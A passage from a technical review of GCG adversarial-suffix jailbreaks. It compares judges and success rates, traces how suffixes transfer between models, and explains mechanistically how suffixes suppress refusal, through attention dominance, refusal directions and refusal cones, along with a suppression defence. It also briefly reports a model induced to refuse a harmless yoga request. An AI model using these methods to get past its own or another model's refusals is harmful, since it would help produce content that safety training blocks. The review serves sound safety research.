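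Two other studies compare judges on GCG suffixes. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to decide whether replies were harmful. The stricter judge in Nguyen and colleagues' study is a different language model that follows the StrongREJECT criteria.

| Study | Model attacked | Refusal-phrase judge | Stricter judge |
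|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 93.3% | 62.6% |
| Tan and colleagues | Llama 3.2-1B | 68.7% | 39.9% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Vicuna-7B | 90% | 34% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 74% | 28% |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Llama 2-7B | 34% | 18% |

The stricter rate is between 38% and 67% of the looser one. If the same proportions held for the suffix that succeeded on 84% of new requests for Llama 2, its stricter rate would be between 32% and 56%. This estimate is rough because the models and judges differ and Tan and colleagues made a new suffix for each request. Meade and colleagues offer more direct evidence, since they optimised each suffix on 25 requests and judged the replies with Llama Guard, a model trained to recognise harmful content. Most of their suffixes raised the success rate by about 50 percentage points or less, even on the model used to find them.

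Some of these figures include requests that the model answers even without an attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, phrase matching counted 30% of Vicuna's replies to plain requests as successes. GCG added 60 percentage points by that measure, but 10 according to the stricter judge. According to the same judge, Qwen3 complied with none of the plain requests, and GCG added 28 points.

The choice of requests still affects the result under a strict judge. When Tan and colleagues at the company Hydrox AI also tried requests for harmful code, the rate rose from 39.9% to 63.4% on Llama 3.2 and from 4.0% to 12.3% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They attribute the low rates on GPT-OSS-20B to its size. But their three models come from different developers with different training methods, and they kept the searches short to save computing power, so size is only one possible explanation.

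### Suffixes that partly make sense

Zou and colleagues were surprised to find that some suffixes are partly readable. One contained a near-English instruction to restate the first sentence and begin with an affirmation, which is almost exactly the behaviour the search was optimising for. The search had produced this phrase by changing an arbitrary string one token at a time. Another suffix contained words about sentences, grammar and punctuation, but no clear instruction. Zou and colleagues had the impression that readable fragments were more common when they optimised a suffix on several requests and models, but they did not measure this.

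Models sometimes act on these fragments. In an example from Meade and colleagues, a suffix found using Google's model Gemma included the name of the film character Yoda and a word about alphabetical order. Gemma answered one request in Yoda's style of speech and another as an alphabetical list. These replies show that at least part of the suffix worked as an ordinary though garbled instruction.

An instruction to begin by agreeing applies equally well to every request, but this does not seem to fully explain universality. Zou and colleagues point out that writing such an instruction by hand is only marginally successful, so the rest of the suffix must be contributing something. Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that many suffixes help the attack even when the reply already starts with an affirmative opening, which should make an instruction to produce one redundant.

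The mix of readable and unreadable suffixes is weak evidence that they work for different reasons. The search rewards any string that makes the target opening likely, so a readable request for that opening is one of many solutions. Zou and colleagues suspect that the readable suffix they found is just one of a number of possible ones. Strings that look nothing alike could still exploit the same weakness, as with image perturbations. The fact that all these suffixes lead to "Sure" is equally weak evidence for a single cause, because the attackers chose that word as the target.

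## How well do suffixes transfer from one model to another?

Anyone who has a model's weights can often weaken its refusals by training it further, so a suffix that works only on an open model adds little to what an attacker can already do. A suffix is a more serious threat when it also works on a commercial model that the attacker can't alter. In the first large test, in 2023, suffixes transferred often to some commercial models and almost never to others. Later results seem to conflict, partly because researchers measured different things.

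### The 2023 experiment

Zou and colleagues made three suffixes to test transfer. They ran GCG twice, with different random seeds, on two sizes of Vicuna. They ran it a third time on those two models plus two sizes of Guanaco, another open chat model. Each search used the same 25 requests and summed the loss over all the requests and models. They then tried the suffixes on 388 other requests and on models not used in the search. The table gives the percentage of requests that succeeded on five commercial models.

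| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain instruction to start with "Sure, here's" | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined into one | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
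| Ensemble (success if any of the four works) | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Of the three original suffixes, one did best on GPT-3.5, succeeding on 47.4% of requests, and a different one did best on GPT-4, at 34.5%. The suffix that did best on GPT-3.5 succeeded on 29.1% of requests for GPT-4. The row for the Vicuna suffixes may also combine results from two suffixes, because it shows whichever did better on each model.

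GPT-4 answered 8.0% of the requests with no attack, 13.1% with a plain instruction to begin by agreeing, and 34.5% with the best suffix. The best suffix succeeded on only about seven of the 388 requests to Claude 2, which had refused all of them without a suffix.

These figures come from the paper's table of results. Its introduction instead gives success rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a later summary gives 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4. The paper doesn't explain the differences. All of these numbers are closer to the ensemble rates than to the rate for any of the three original suffixes alone.

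Suffixes often transferred better to open models. Zou and colleagues report success rates near 100% on several that they had not used in the search, and a markedly lower rate on ChatGLM-6B. One of the near-perfect results was on Pythia-12B, but the plain "Sure, here's" instruction did just as well there, so that result is weak evidence about the suffixes. It is also unclear what the plotted rates represent, because the text describes them as the best of three suffixes and the caption describes them as an average, and those two figures could be very different.

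Some of the paper's best-known examples also had human help. The harmful reply it shows from Claude 2 required an extra step earlier in the conversation, which a person had devised. For GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request on which the suffixes had failed, and nearly all of those requests then succeeded. A determined attacker could do the same, but these successes reflect the combined effect of the suffix and a person's help.

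### What the ensemble rate measures

The ensemble rate allows four attempts per request, so it overstates how often a single suffix works. On GPT-3.5, it is 39 percentage points higher than the rate for the best original suffix.

Most of that gap comes from the joined suffix, a single string about three times as long as the others. It reached 79.6% on GPT-3.5, close to the ensemble rate. On GPT-4 the joined suffix did worse than its parts. Zou and colleagues found that GPT-4 more often failed to interpret such a long input and replied with a request for clarification. The best single string for GPT-4 was still the one with 34.5%, compared with 46.9% for the ensemble.

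The ensemble rate also contains a clue about how much the suffixes have in common. Suppose that the better Vicuna suffix, the Vicuna and Guanaco suffix and the joined suffix had succeeded on GPT-4 independently of one another. The share of requests on which at least one worked would then have been

1 − (1 − 0.345)(1 − 0.291)(1 − 0.242) ≈ 65%.

The actual figure was 46.9%, even with a fourth suffix included, so the suffixes tended to succeed on the same requests. Some overlap was inevitable, because GPT-4 answered 8% of the requests anyway and the joined suffix contained the other three. But some requests also seem easier to attack than others, whatever the suffix. When Ball and colleagues tested suffixes on the models used to find them, many of the suffixes worked on the same requests. Each new suffix an attacker collects should therefore raise the overall success rate by less.

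The PaLM 2 figures are inflated in another way. Zou and colleagues used a random setting for this model, checked eight replies to each prompt, and counted a success if any of the eight was harmful. With four suffixes, a request could get up to 32 chances. If every reply had the same independent chance p of being harmful, a rate of 36.1% over eight replies would require only

1 − (1 − p)⁸ = 0.361, or p ≈ 5.4%.

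Requests differ in difficulty, so the true average could be higher. Still, the PaLM 2 column isn't comparable with the columns for the GPT and Claude models, which the researchers set to give the same reply each time.

### Why a longer search can transfer less

During the search on four models, Zou and colleagues tracked how well the current suffix worked on commercial models. In the first half of the run, the loss on the four models fell sharply and transfer rose. In the second half, the loss levelled off and transfer began to fall.

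They interpret this as possible overfitting. The search measures a suffix only by its effect on the source models. If a replacement lowers the loss on Vicuna by 0.2 but makes GPT-3.5 more likely to refuse, the search accepts it, because the total loss doesn't include GPT-3.5. Early in the run, many replacements may help on almost any model. Once the search has used these up, the remaining gains may come from peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco.

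If so, a GCG suffix exploits a mixture of shared and model-specific weaknesses, and its success on the source model doesn't reveal the proportions. The repair reading holds only if the shared part is large. Similarly, in the earlier work on image classifiers, the perturbations that were least effective against the networks they were made for transferred best to others.

The evidence comes from a single run, so the point at which transfer began to fall may be partly due to chance. The final suffixes had the lowest loss on the source models, so earlier versions might have transferred better than the table suggests. But an attacker would have to try several versions on a target to know which one to keep.

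### A replication on 13 open models

Meade and colleagues tested how reliable this kind of transfer is. They made three suffixes with each of three groups of source models: Vicuna-7B alone, two sizes of Vicuna, and two sizes each of Vicuna and Guanaco. These groups were the same, or nearly the same, as those that had produced transferable suffixes in 2023. They then tried the suffixes on 13 open models. As in their tests on new requests, Llama Guard judged the replies, and the results are given as gains over the success rate without a suffix.

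The suffixes transferred inconsistently between models. Suffixes from two of the three groups had some effect on the open model MPT-7B-Chat, and those made only with Vicuna models also worked somewhat on Guanaco-7B. The mean gain was zero on Gemma-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Starling-7B-beta. The test used the same 25 requests as the search for suffixes, which should have made success easier, so unfamiliar requests can't explain the failures.

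Nine suffixes is a small sample. Even if 28% of such searches produced a suffix that worked on Llama 2, all nine would fail about one time in 20. A wider test makes bad luck a less likely explanation. The researchers made suffixes on 21 models or groups of models, then picked the source whose suffixes transferred best to each target. Even the best sources showed almost no transfer to Llama-2-7B-Chat or Starling-7B-beta.

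Suffixes also failed to transfer between the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, which come from the same developer and have similar designs. The failure from the smaller model to the larger is the better evidence that closely related models needn't share a weakness that GCG can exploit. Suffixes made on the larger model had an average gain of only 4 points on that model itself, so there was little success to transfer to the smaller one.

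Searching for suffixes on several resistant models at once didn't reliably produce ones that worked on those models. Two of the three suffixes optimized on both sizes of Llama 2 produced no harmful replies from either.

### Preference training and imitation

Llama 2, Gemma and Starling, the models that resisted transferred suffixes best, were all trained with preference optimisation, which is training on preferences between answers. Meade and colleagues contrast them with models trained only to imitate example answers.

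In their most useful comparison, they trained a version of Llama 2 that had no chat training to imitate the replies of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The imitation was almost as safe as the original on plain harmful requests, giving harmful replies to an average of 0.2% of them across five test sets, compared with 0% for the original. But GCG broke the imitation within the first few steps of the search, while the original took much longer and was harder to break.

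One possible reason is that imitation only makes good answers more likely, whereas preference optimisation also makes bad ones less likely. In a model trained only to imitate, a compliant answer may therefore be almost as likely as the refusal, so a suffix only has to change the probabilities slightly to produce it. The experiment didn't test this explanation.

The contrast also has exceptions. OpenChat-3.5-7B resisted transferred suffixes even though it was trained without preference optimisation. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI trained on human preferences, was the easiest commercial target in 2023. Meade and colleagues also found transfer to GPT-3.5, but little to GPT-4.

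The models also received different instructions, which complicates the comparison. Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat got a long opening message that told them to avoid harmful, unethical or illegal content, while Vicuna and Guanaco got a short one that told them to be helpful and polite. OpenChat's resistance may therefore be partly due to its instructions. But instructions can't explain the whole pattern, because Gemma resisted with no opening message, and the imitation of Llama 2 was vulnerable even though its training had included the long message.

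Ball and colleagues found that suffixes transferred more easily from Llama 3.2 to Qwen 2.5 than the other way. Transfer to Llama 3.2 was so rare that they couldn't identify statistically what made it succeed. In both studies, transfer seems to depend heavily on how well the target model resists attack, so a suffix's transfer rate reflects the target at least as much as the suffix.

### How both results can be right

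Meade and colleagues say their findings don't contradict the 2023 findings. When they repeated part of the original transfer test on four open models, using the same 388 requests and the refusal-phrase judge, they got similar and sometimes higher success rates. The disagreement comes from the choices described below.

| | 2023 experiment | Replication on 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets | Commercial models, and open models with mostly weak refusal training | Open models, including six with preference optimisation |
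| Test requests | 388 not used in the search | The 25 used in the search |
| Judge | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard |
| Replies that were harmful without a suffix | Shown separately | Subtracted |
| How results were combined | Best suffix, or any of several | Average of three suffixes |

The stricter judge and the subtraction both lower the measured success rate, but they can't reduce frequent success to zero. The choice of target models probably matters more, because the replication included several that resist GCG even when the attacker has their weights.

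The last row reflects different ideas of what it means for an attack to work. Suppose three searches produce suffixes with gains of 0, 0 and 60 points on some target. An attacker who can try all three needs only the best one. To judge whether GCG is reliable, though, one should look at the average gain, which is 20 points, and the number of failed searches, which is two.

Meade and colleagues define their claim in the second way. By "reliably" they mean that most runs of GCG find a good suffix, and by "consistently" they mean that a suffix works on most other models. Their claim therefore allows for some suffixes transferring to preference-optimised models. They draw few conclusions about commercial models, since a company may have blocked known attacks or added filters without saying so. The 2023 results call for the same caution, because Zou and colleagues noted that a filter in Claude's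 chat interface seemed to screen requests before the model processed them, which could make Claude itself look more resistant than it was.

The title of the 2024 preprint states that universal triggers "are not universal". The 2025 journal version, *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*, makes the weaker claim that triggers do not transfer consistently. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, since triggers did transfer to some models in the experiments.

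Even the narrower claim applies only to GCG in its ordinary form. *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals* (Huang, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reported transfer rates of 76% on GPT-4o, 48% on o1-preview, 66% on o3-mini and 90% on DeepSeek's reasoning model, so it is hard to maintain that transfer to preference-trained models is rare in general. A better search may succeed where another fails, as with AutoPrompt and GCG on Llama 2.

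This favours the reuse reading in one respect, because an attacker needs only one method that works. Its implications for the repair reading are less clear, because high transfer between models from different companies suggests that they share a weakness but doesn't show whether developers could remove it.

### Newer measurements

Two other recent studies measured the transfer of ordinary GCG suffixes. In *Safeguarding Efficacy in Large Language Models* (2025), the suffixes succeeded on 9.0% of attempts against Llama 2, their original target, 7.5% against Phi-2, 15.5% against GPT-3.5 and 17.0% against GPT-4. The paper takes the higher rates on the GPT models as a sign that suffixes exploit fundamental weaknesses shared across models.

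The numbers don't support a conclusion that strong. A suffix can succeed more often on the target model simply because that model refuses less firmly. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-4 answered 8% of requests with nothing added, so the suffix might not account for all of a 17% success rate. The two studies may also have used different requests and judges, so subtracting one figure from the other wouldn't reliably estimate how much the suffix helped.

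The same study tested TAP, an attack in which one language model writes and refines readable prompts against another. Its prompts transferred to GPT-4 on 9.5% of attempts, compared with 17.0% for the GCG suffixes, though TAP did slightly better on Phi-2. The GPT-4 result is weak evidence that unreadable strings need not be more specific to one model than ordinary prose.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers newer models but a different kind of attack. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them instead of the user's instructions. The researchers found suffixes for these hidden instructions on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and tried them unchanged on seven other models.

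The transfer test covered 20 pairs of tasks and included only suffixes that had worked at least some of the time on Qwen3-4B. Excluding suffixes that never worked on that model makes the result a better measure of transfer, because they would otherwise count as failures to transfer. It also makes the rates higher than an attacker would get by using every suffix the search produced.

Within the Qwen3 family, the suffixes succeeded on about 22% to 36% of attempts. They succeeded less often on larger models, and least often on a version with 235 billion parameters that reasons at length before answering. Outside the family, transfer mostly failed. The main exception was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, where suffixes made for one task succeeded on 1.9% of attempts and universal suffixes on 7.7%.

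The researchers conclude that GCG suffixes are largely specific to a model family. That is less transfer than the 2023 experiment suggested, but more than in Llama 2, where suffixes didn't transfer even between two sizes of the same model. The difference from Llama 2 may arise because resisting an injection depends on whose instructions the agent follows, while Llama 2's training concerned which requests to refuse. Results on injection may therefore not carry over to refusal, or vice versa.

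These studies also leave open how well suffixes overcome refusal in the commercial models released during 2026. The two that tested refusal are from 2025 and used earlier models, and the 2026 study tested injections instead.

### Image jailbreaks that don't transfer

If a chat model accepts images, an attacker can search for one that makes the model answer harmful requests, adjusting its pixels until the attack works. This search is easier than one over tokens because pixels can change by tiny amounts. Perturbations transferred well between image classifiers, so these images might transfer between chat models too.

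In 2024, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether adversarial images transfer among more than 40 open vision-language models. One image could work for many requests on the models used to make it, but it had little or no effect on other models, even those that shared the same language model or image-processing component. Using several models at once to make an image didn't generally help. Images transferred partially only between nearly identical models, such as two versions saved at different points in the same training run.

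The images were therefore universal but not transferable, perhaps partly because the search was easy. An image has so many pixels to adjust that the search can fit it very closely to the source model, as GCG seemed to do with suffixes late in its run. A suffix has only a few tokens, which may force the search towards strings that other models also respond to. If so, the difficulty of searching over text makes suffixes more likely to transfer.

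## What does a suffix do inside the model, and is it one mechanism or several?

Transfer rates can't show whether two dissimilar suffixes succeed for the same reason, because they are based only on a model's inputs and outputs. Researchers who have a model's weights can trace how a suffix affects its internal computation. In the small models they have examined, successful suffixes mostly act on a few tokens just before the reply, where their influence displaces that of the request. Refusal seems less unified, because several different changes to a model's activations can switch it off.

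### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the token's activation, and updates it through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second step then transforms each token's activation separately. After the last layer, the final token's activation determines the probabilities for the next token.

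The template's closing tokens, the markers just before the reply, come after both the request and the suffix, so their activations can reflect both. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* uses them to find the refusal direction. Let μ be the mean activation over 128 harmful requests and ν the mean over 128 harmless ones, both at the same layer and closing token. The direction is

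r = μ − ν.

Each pairing of a layer with a closing token gives one candidate. The researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing the model's other behaviour least.

They then tested the direction by removing it and by adding it. If r̂ is r scaled to length 1, removal replaces every activation x with

x′ = x − r̂(r̂ · x),

which sets the component along r̂ to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Addition replaces x with x + r at a single layer. In an invented example with two numbers per activation, suppose harmful requests average (3, 1) and harmless ones average (1, 1), so r is (2, 0). Removal turns a harmful request's activation of (2.8, 1.5) into (0, 1.5). Addition turns a harmless request's activation of (1.1, 0.7) into (3.1, 0.7), close to the harmful average.

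The researchers tried this on 13 open chat models with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Removing the direction made the models answer harmful requests that they had refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For instance, when asked to list the benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B produced a refusal stating that yoga could be dangerous.

The "refusal direction" is named for its effect, and the paper leaves open whether it represents something else, such as harm or danger. Removing it doesn't always end refusal. With the direction removed, the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 gave harmful answers to 79.9% of a standard set of requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% when it had its default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Something besides this direction therefore seems able to sustain refusal in Llama 2. The Qwen models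 showed no such gap between the two conditions.

### One suffix and 128 requests

The same paper tested how an adversarial suffix affects the refusal direction, r, in Qwen 1.8B Chat. The researchers ran the model on 128 harmful requests in three forms: alone, with one adversarial suffix, and with a new random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and r, which is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was high for the requests alone and stayed high with random suffixes, but with the adversarial suffix it fell to about the level of harmless requests.

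They also looked at the attention heads, the parallel units that carry out each attention step. Each head assigns its own weights to the earlier tokens, which set how much information it takes from each one. In the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction, these weights normally fall mainly on the request. Adding the adversarial suffix shifted them to the suffix, and the heads contributed less to the refusal direction.

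The results from 128 requests show fairly clearly how this suffix behaves on this model, but not how suffixes differ, because only one was tested. Even if only half of all successful suffixes worked this way, a test of one chosen at random would have a 50% chance of showing the effect.

### Cutting the route from the suffix to the reply

Ben-Tov and colleagues studied far more suffixes. They collected 1,200 single-request suffixes for the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. These came from only 300 runs of GCG, because the researchers also kept some suffixes from intermediate steps. Suffixes from the same run share a history, so the collection contains fewer than 1,200 independent examples.

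Universality varied widely within this collection, and it also varies between models. When the researchers made 30 new suffixes per model in the ordinary way, one request at a time, average universality was 35% on Qwen 2.5 (1.5 billion parameters), 11% on Gemma 2 and 2% on Llama 3.1 (8 billion).

To find where the suffixes act, Ben-Tov and colleagues used attention knockout, which stops information from passing directly from one token to a later one. An attention head computes a score for each earlier token and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, so setting a score to minus infinity makes its weight zero. In 1,000 successful attacks on Gemma 2, they blocked attention to the suffix from one group of later tokens at a time, in all layers. The attacks almost always failed when the closing template tokens could not attend to the suffix, but only occasionally failed when the affirmative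 opening of the reply could not.

The suffix seems to do more than make the reply start with "Sure". With the cut in place, the attacks still failed almost every time when the researchers forced the reply to begin with that word, or with spaces or punctuation. When they wrote the whole affirmative opening into the reply, the cut still stopped more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The remaining attacks may have succeeded because a ready-made opening is often enough to get a harmful answer without any suffix.

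The researchers also used patching to test the reverse, whether the activity at the closing tokens is enough to produce a jailbreak. They made 300 pairs of prompts with the same request, one with a suffix that failed and one with a suffix that worked. They ran the failed prompt but replaced the output of every attention step at the closing tokens with the corresponding output from the successful prompt. In most cases, the model then answered the request, even though the failed suffix was still in the prompt. Extending the replacement a few tokens into the reply made jailbreaks slightly more frequent. This fits other evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply.

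The patching test is less specific than the knockout because it does not isolate the suffix's contribution. The copied outputs combine information from all earlier tokens, including the request and the template. Together, the two tests are good evidence that GCG suffixes on Gemma 2 work largely through the closing tokens.

### How far the suffix crowds out the request

Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much of the information that reaches the last closing token comes from the suffix. In one head, token i contributes to token j the vector

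Yᵢ→ⱼ = Aⱼᵢ Xᵢ W,

where Aⱼᵢ is the attention weight, Xᵢ is token i's activation and W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. Let Y be the sum of these vectors over all heads and all contributing tokens, and let Y_T be the part that comes from a group of tokens T, such as the suffix. The group's dominance score is

D_T = (Y_T · Y) ÷ ‖Y‖².

The scores of all the groups add up to 1. For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1), the request (0, 1) and the template (1, 0), the total is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. The suffix's dot product with the total is 14, so the suffix scores 14 ÷ 20 = 0.7. The request scores 0.1 and the template 0.2. A group whose dot product with the total is negative gets a negative score.

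The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests. The other kinds included random words, irrelevant facts, formatting instructions and hand-written demands for an affirmative reply. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes were more than 1.5 times as dominant as any other kind, including the hand-written jailbreaks. In one example from Gemma 2, the influence of a bomb-making request began to fade after layer 7, and the suffix became dominant after layer 15.

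More dominant suffixes also tended to be more universal. The researchers averaged each suffix's dominance over the 30 requests, then ranked 350 suffixes by dominance and by universality. At layer 20, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.55, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.62. They chose the layer using only 10 of the requests and found similar values on the other 20. For 100 suffixes on Qwen 2.5, the correlation was 0.62 at layer 21. Some suffixes came from the same run, so the uncertainty is probably larger than the confidence interval indicates.

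A correlation of 0.55 accounts for about 30% of the variation in the rankings, so most of what makes one suffix more universal than another remains unexplained. The link between dominance and universality also appeared among attacks that ended in refusal, so it is not just a side effect of success. Dominance seems to be a cause of universality, since suffixes became more universal when the search encouraged dominance.

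These results suggest why one string can work on requests about unrelated subjects. To refuse, the model needs information about the request to reach the tokens that shape the reply. A suffix that crowds out this information doesn't have to be adapted to the subject. The single suffix studied on Qwen 1.8B fits this account, since it drew attention away from the request in the heads that normally write to the refusal direction. But Ben-Tov and colleagues mainly measured the size of the suffix's contribution and left its relation to the refusal direction for future work.

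### Suppressing the effect

If suffixes work by crowding out the request, weakening that effect should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's message to the closing tokens by attention weight and scaled the top 1% down to a tenth of their size. The method requires neither training nor knowledge of which part of the message is a suffix.

| | Gemma 2 (2B) | Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
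|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success before suppression | 60.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| Attack success after suppression | 9.3% | 16.3% | 23.7% |
| Loss on a general knowledge test | 1.0 points | 0.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Link between dominance and universality | 0.55 | 0.62 | Not reported |
| Knockout and patching tests | Yes | No | No |

For each of the three models, the researchers chose 1,500 prompts so that 60% were successful attacks, which makes the drop in the success rate more informative than the starting rate. Success fell by a factor of 2.5 to 6, depending on the model, while scores on a test of general helpfulness fell by about 2 points or less.

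The suffixes came from searches on the unmodified models, so the experiment did not test an adaptive attack. Someone who searched against a protected model might find suffixes that spread their influence over more contributions or work in some other way. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the account of how existing suffixes work than for suppression as a lasting repair.

### More than one direction controls refusal

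Refusal could have several internal causes even if suffixes share a common route. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradients to search for other directions that control refusal. To qualify, a direction had to make refusal steadily more likely as more of it was added, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones.

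They found whole regions of such directions, which they call refusal cones. If b₁ to b_N are perpendicular directions of length 1, the cone they form contains every nonzero combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0.

The λs can't be negative because subtracting one direction could cancel the effect of another. To test a cone, the researchers sampled 256 directions from it and removed them one at a time. They found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. In cones with more dimensions, more of the sampled directions worked poorly, especially in small models. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones, perhaps because their activations have more room for separate directions. An activation in the 14-billion-parameter model has 5,120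 numbers, compared with 1,536 in the 1.5-billion one.

The number of working directions can't be the number of mechanisms, because even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions. Counting only perpendicular directions doesn't give the number of mechanisms either, because they can still affect each other. Removing a direction v from an activation leaves the component along a perpendicular direction r unchanged at that point, but later layers compute new activations from the altered one, and the change along v can weaken the component along r there. Wollschläger and colleagues found a direction perpendicular to the ordinary refusal direction, and removing either one weakened the other in later layers.

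They therefore defined a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x_l be the activation at layer l in a normal run, and let x_l(−μ) be the activation when the researchers remove μ throughout the model. Two directions λ and μ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

cos(x_l, λ) = cos(x_l(−μ), λ) and cos(x_l, μ) = cos(x_l(−λ), μ).

These equalities mean that removing either direction does not change how strongly the other is present. The search penalises departures from them, so the directions it finds satisfy them approximately.

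It found several directions that were nearly independent of the ordinary refusal direction and of one another. Removing any one of them produced more harmful answers than removing a random direction, though the directions found later had weaker effects. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, the success rate kept rising as the researchers removed more of them together, and once they removed four, it was higher than when they removed the ordinary refusal direction. Removing several ordinary refusal directions taken from different layers brought no such gain. The independent directions therefore seem to capture different parts of refusal.

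The directions may not be fully separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues trained all of them towards the same target replies, which they had produced by removing or adding the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that shared targets may limit how distinct the results can be.

They also tested whether text can suppress an independent direction, or whether that requires changing activations directly. They ran GCG with an added objective of suppressing one of these directions. The resulting suffixes greatly weakened it and succeeded 36% of the time, about as often as removing the direction from the activations. But the search still optimized for an affirmative opening, and the reported measurement covers only the independent direction. The suffixes could therefore have also suppressed the ordinary direction, or worked through the same attention mechanism as other GCG suffixes.

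### Why several directions need not mean several vulnerabilities

The number of directions need not equal the number of weaknesses. Suppose a harmful request produces a signal of 0.8 along each of two independent directions, and the model refuses when the total exceeds a threshold.

| Change to the model or prompt | First signal | Second signal | Total | Refuses if threshold is 1.0 | Refuses if threshold is 0.5 |
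|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 | Yes | Yes |
| Remove first direction | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No | Yes |
| Remove both directions | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Suffix that blocks 80% of the request's influence | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.32 | No | No |

With a threshold of 1.0, an attacker can succeed by removing either direction. With a threshold of 0.5, each direction is a backup for the other, which makes the model safer. The suffix defeats the model in both cases because both signals depend on information from the request. A model with several refusal directions can therefore have a single vulnerability to suffixes. A model with one refusal direction can also have several vulnerabilities, since different suffixes could weaken that direction in different ways.

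### Recognising harm and refusing are different steps

Sparse autoencoders offer another way to count mechanisms. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large set, and many of these features have a recognisable meaning. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) used this method on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) to look for the 20 features that most affected refusal in each of seven categories of harm.

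Seven features on Gemma and ten on Llama appeared in all seven lists. Reversing these shared features produced more harmful answers than reversing the features specific to a category, even on requests from that category. The researchers interpret the shared features as refusal and most of the specific ones as kinds of harm. The harm features also help activate the refusal features. Reversing the harm features reduced the refusal features' activity by about half on both models, while reversing random features reduced it by 5% on Gemma and 19% on Llama.

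These results help explain why one suffix can work on many subjects. A suffix that weakens the shared features can reduce refusals about drugs, fraud and violence all at once. But the counts depend partly on the method, which was limited to features close to the ordinary refusal direction and kept only 20 per category. It could have missed other mechanisms.

The evidence about GCG in particular is weaker still, because Yeo and colleagues found GCG ineffective on both Gemma and Llama and used readable suffixes containing words such as "fictional" and "satirical" instead. New GCG suffixes have low average universality on the same two models, which makes this failure less surprising. The readable suffixes reduced the refusal features' activity by 72% on Gemma and 35% on Llama. In one Gemma example, reversing the harm features added little once the word "fictional" had weakened the refusal features,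 so the two changes seem to act on the same later step.

Disguised requests, which reword the harmful instruction and add no suffix, had a similar effect. Compared with plain versions of the same requests, successful disguises reduced the refusal features' activity by 73% on Gemma and 40% on Llama, while failed ones reduced it by 18% and 10%. On Llama, successful disguises reduced the harm features' activity by only 10%, so Llama apparently still represented these requests as harmful but did not refuse them.

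*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises a similar finding from 2025. Zhao and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness at the end of the request and another for refusal at the closing template tokens. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful. This may also explain why the suffix on Qwen 1.8B greatly weakened the refusal direction, while a 2023 study led by Andy Zou found that suffixes barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

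### The number of directions depends on training

Most refusals begin in much the same way, which may be why refusal is so concentrated. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tested this idea on OLMo 2, an open model with 1 billion parameters. It measured concentration by stable rank, which is the sum of a matrix's squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In the earlier example of three images, the squared singular values were 2.28 and 0.72, so the stable rank is 3.00 ÷ 2.28, or about 1.3.

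Labunets took the activations for 60 harmful requests and subtracted the average activation for harmless ones. The resulting matrix had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, out of a possible 60. A mathematical argument links this low rank to the first token of the refusals used in training. If f is the share of refusals that begin with the most common first token, the matrix that records the first tokens has a stable rank of 1 ÷ f, which is 1 when every refusal begins with "I" and 16 when refusals are divided evenly among 16 first tokens. Training on repetitive openings pushes the activations for different requests in nearly the same direction, although later computation can change how closely they align.

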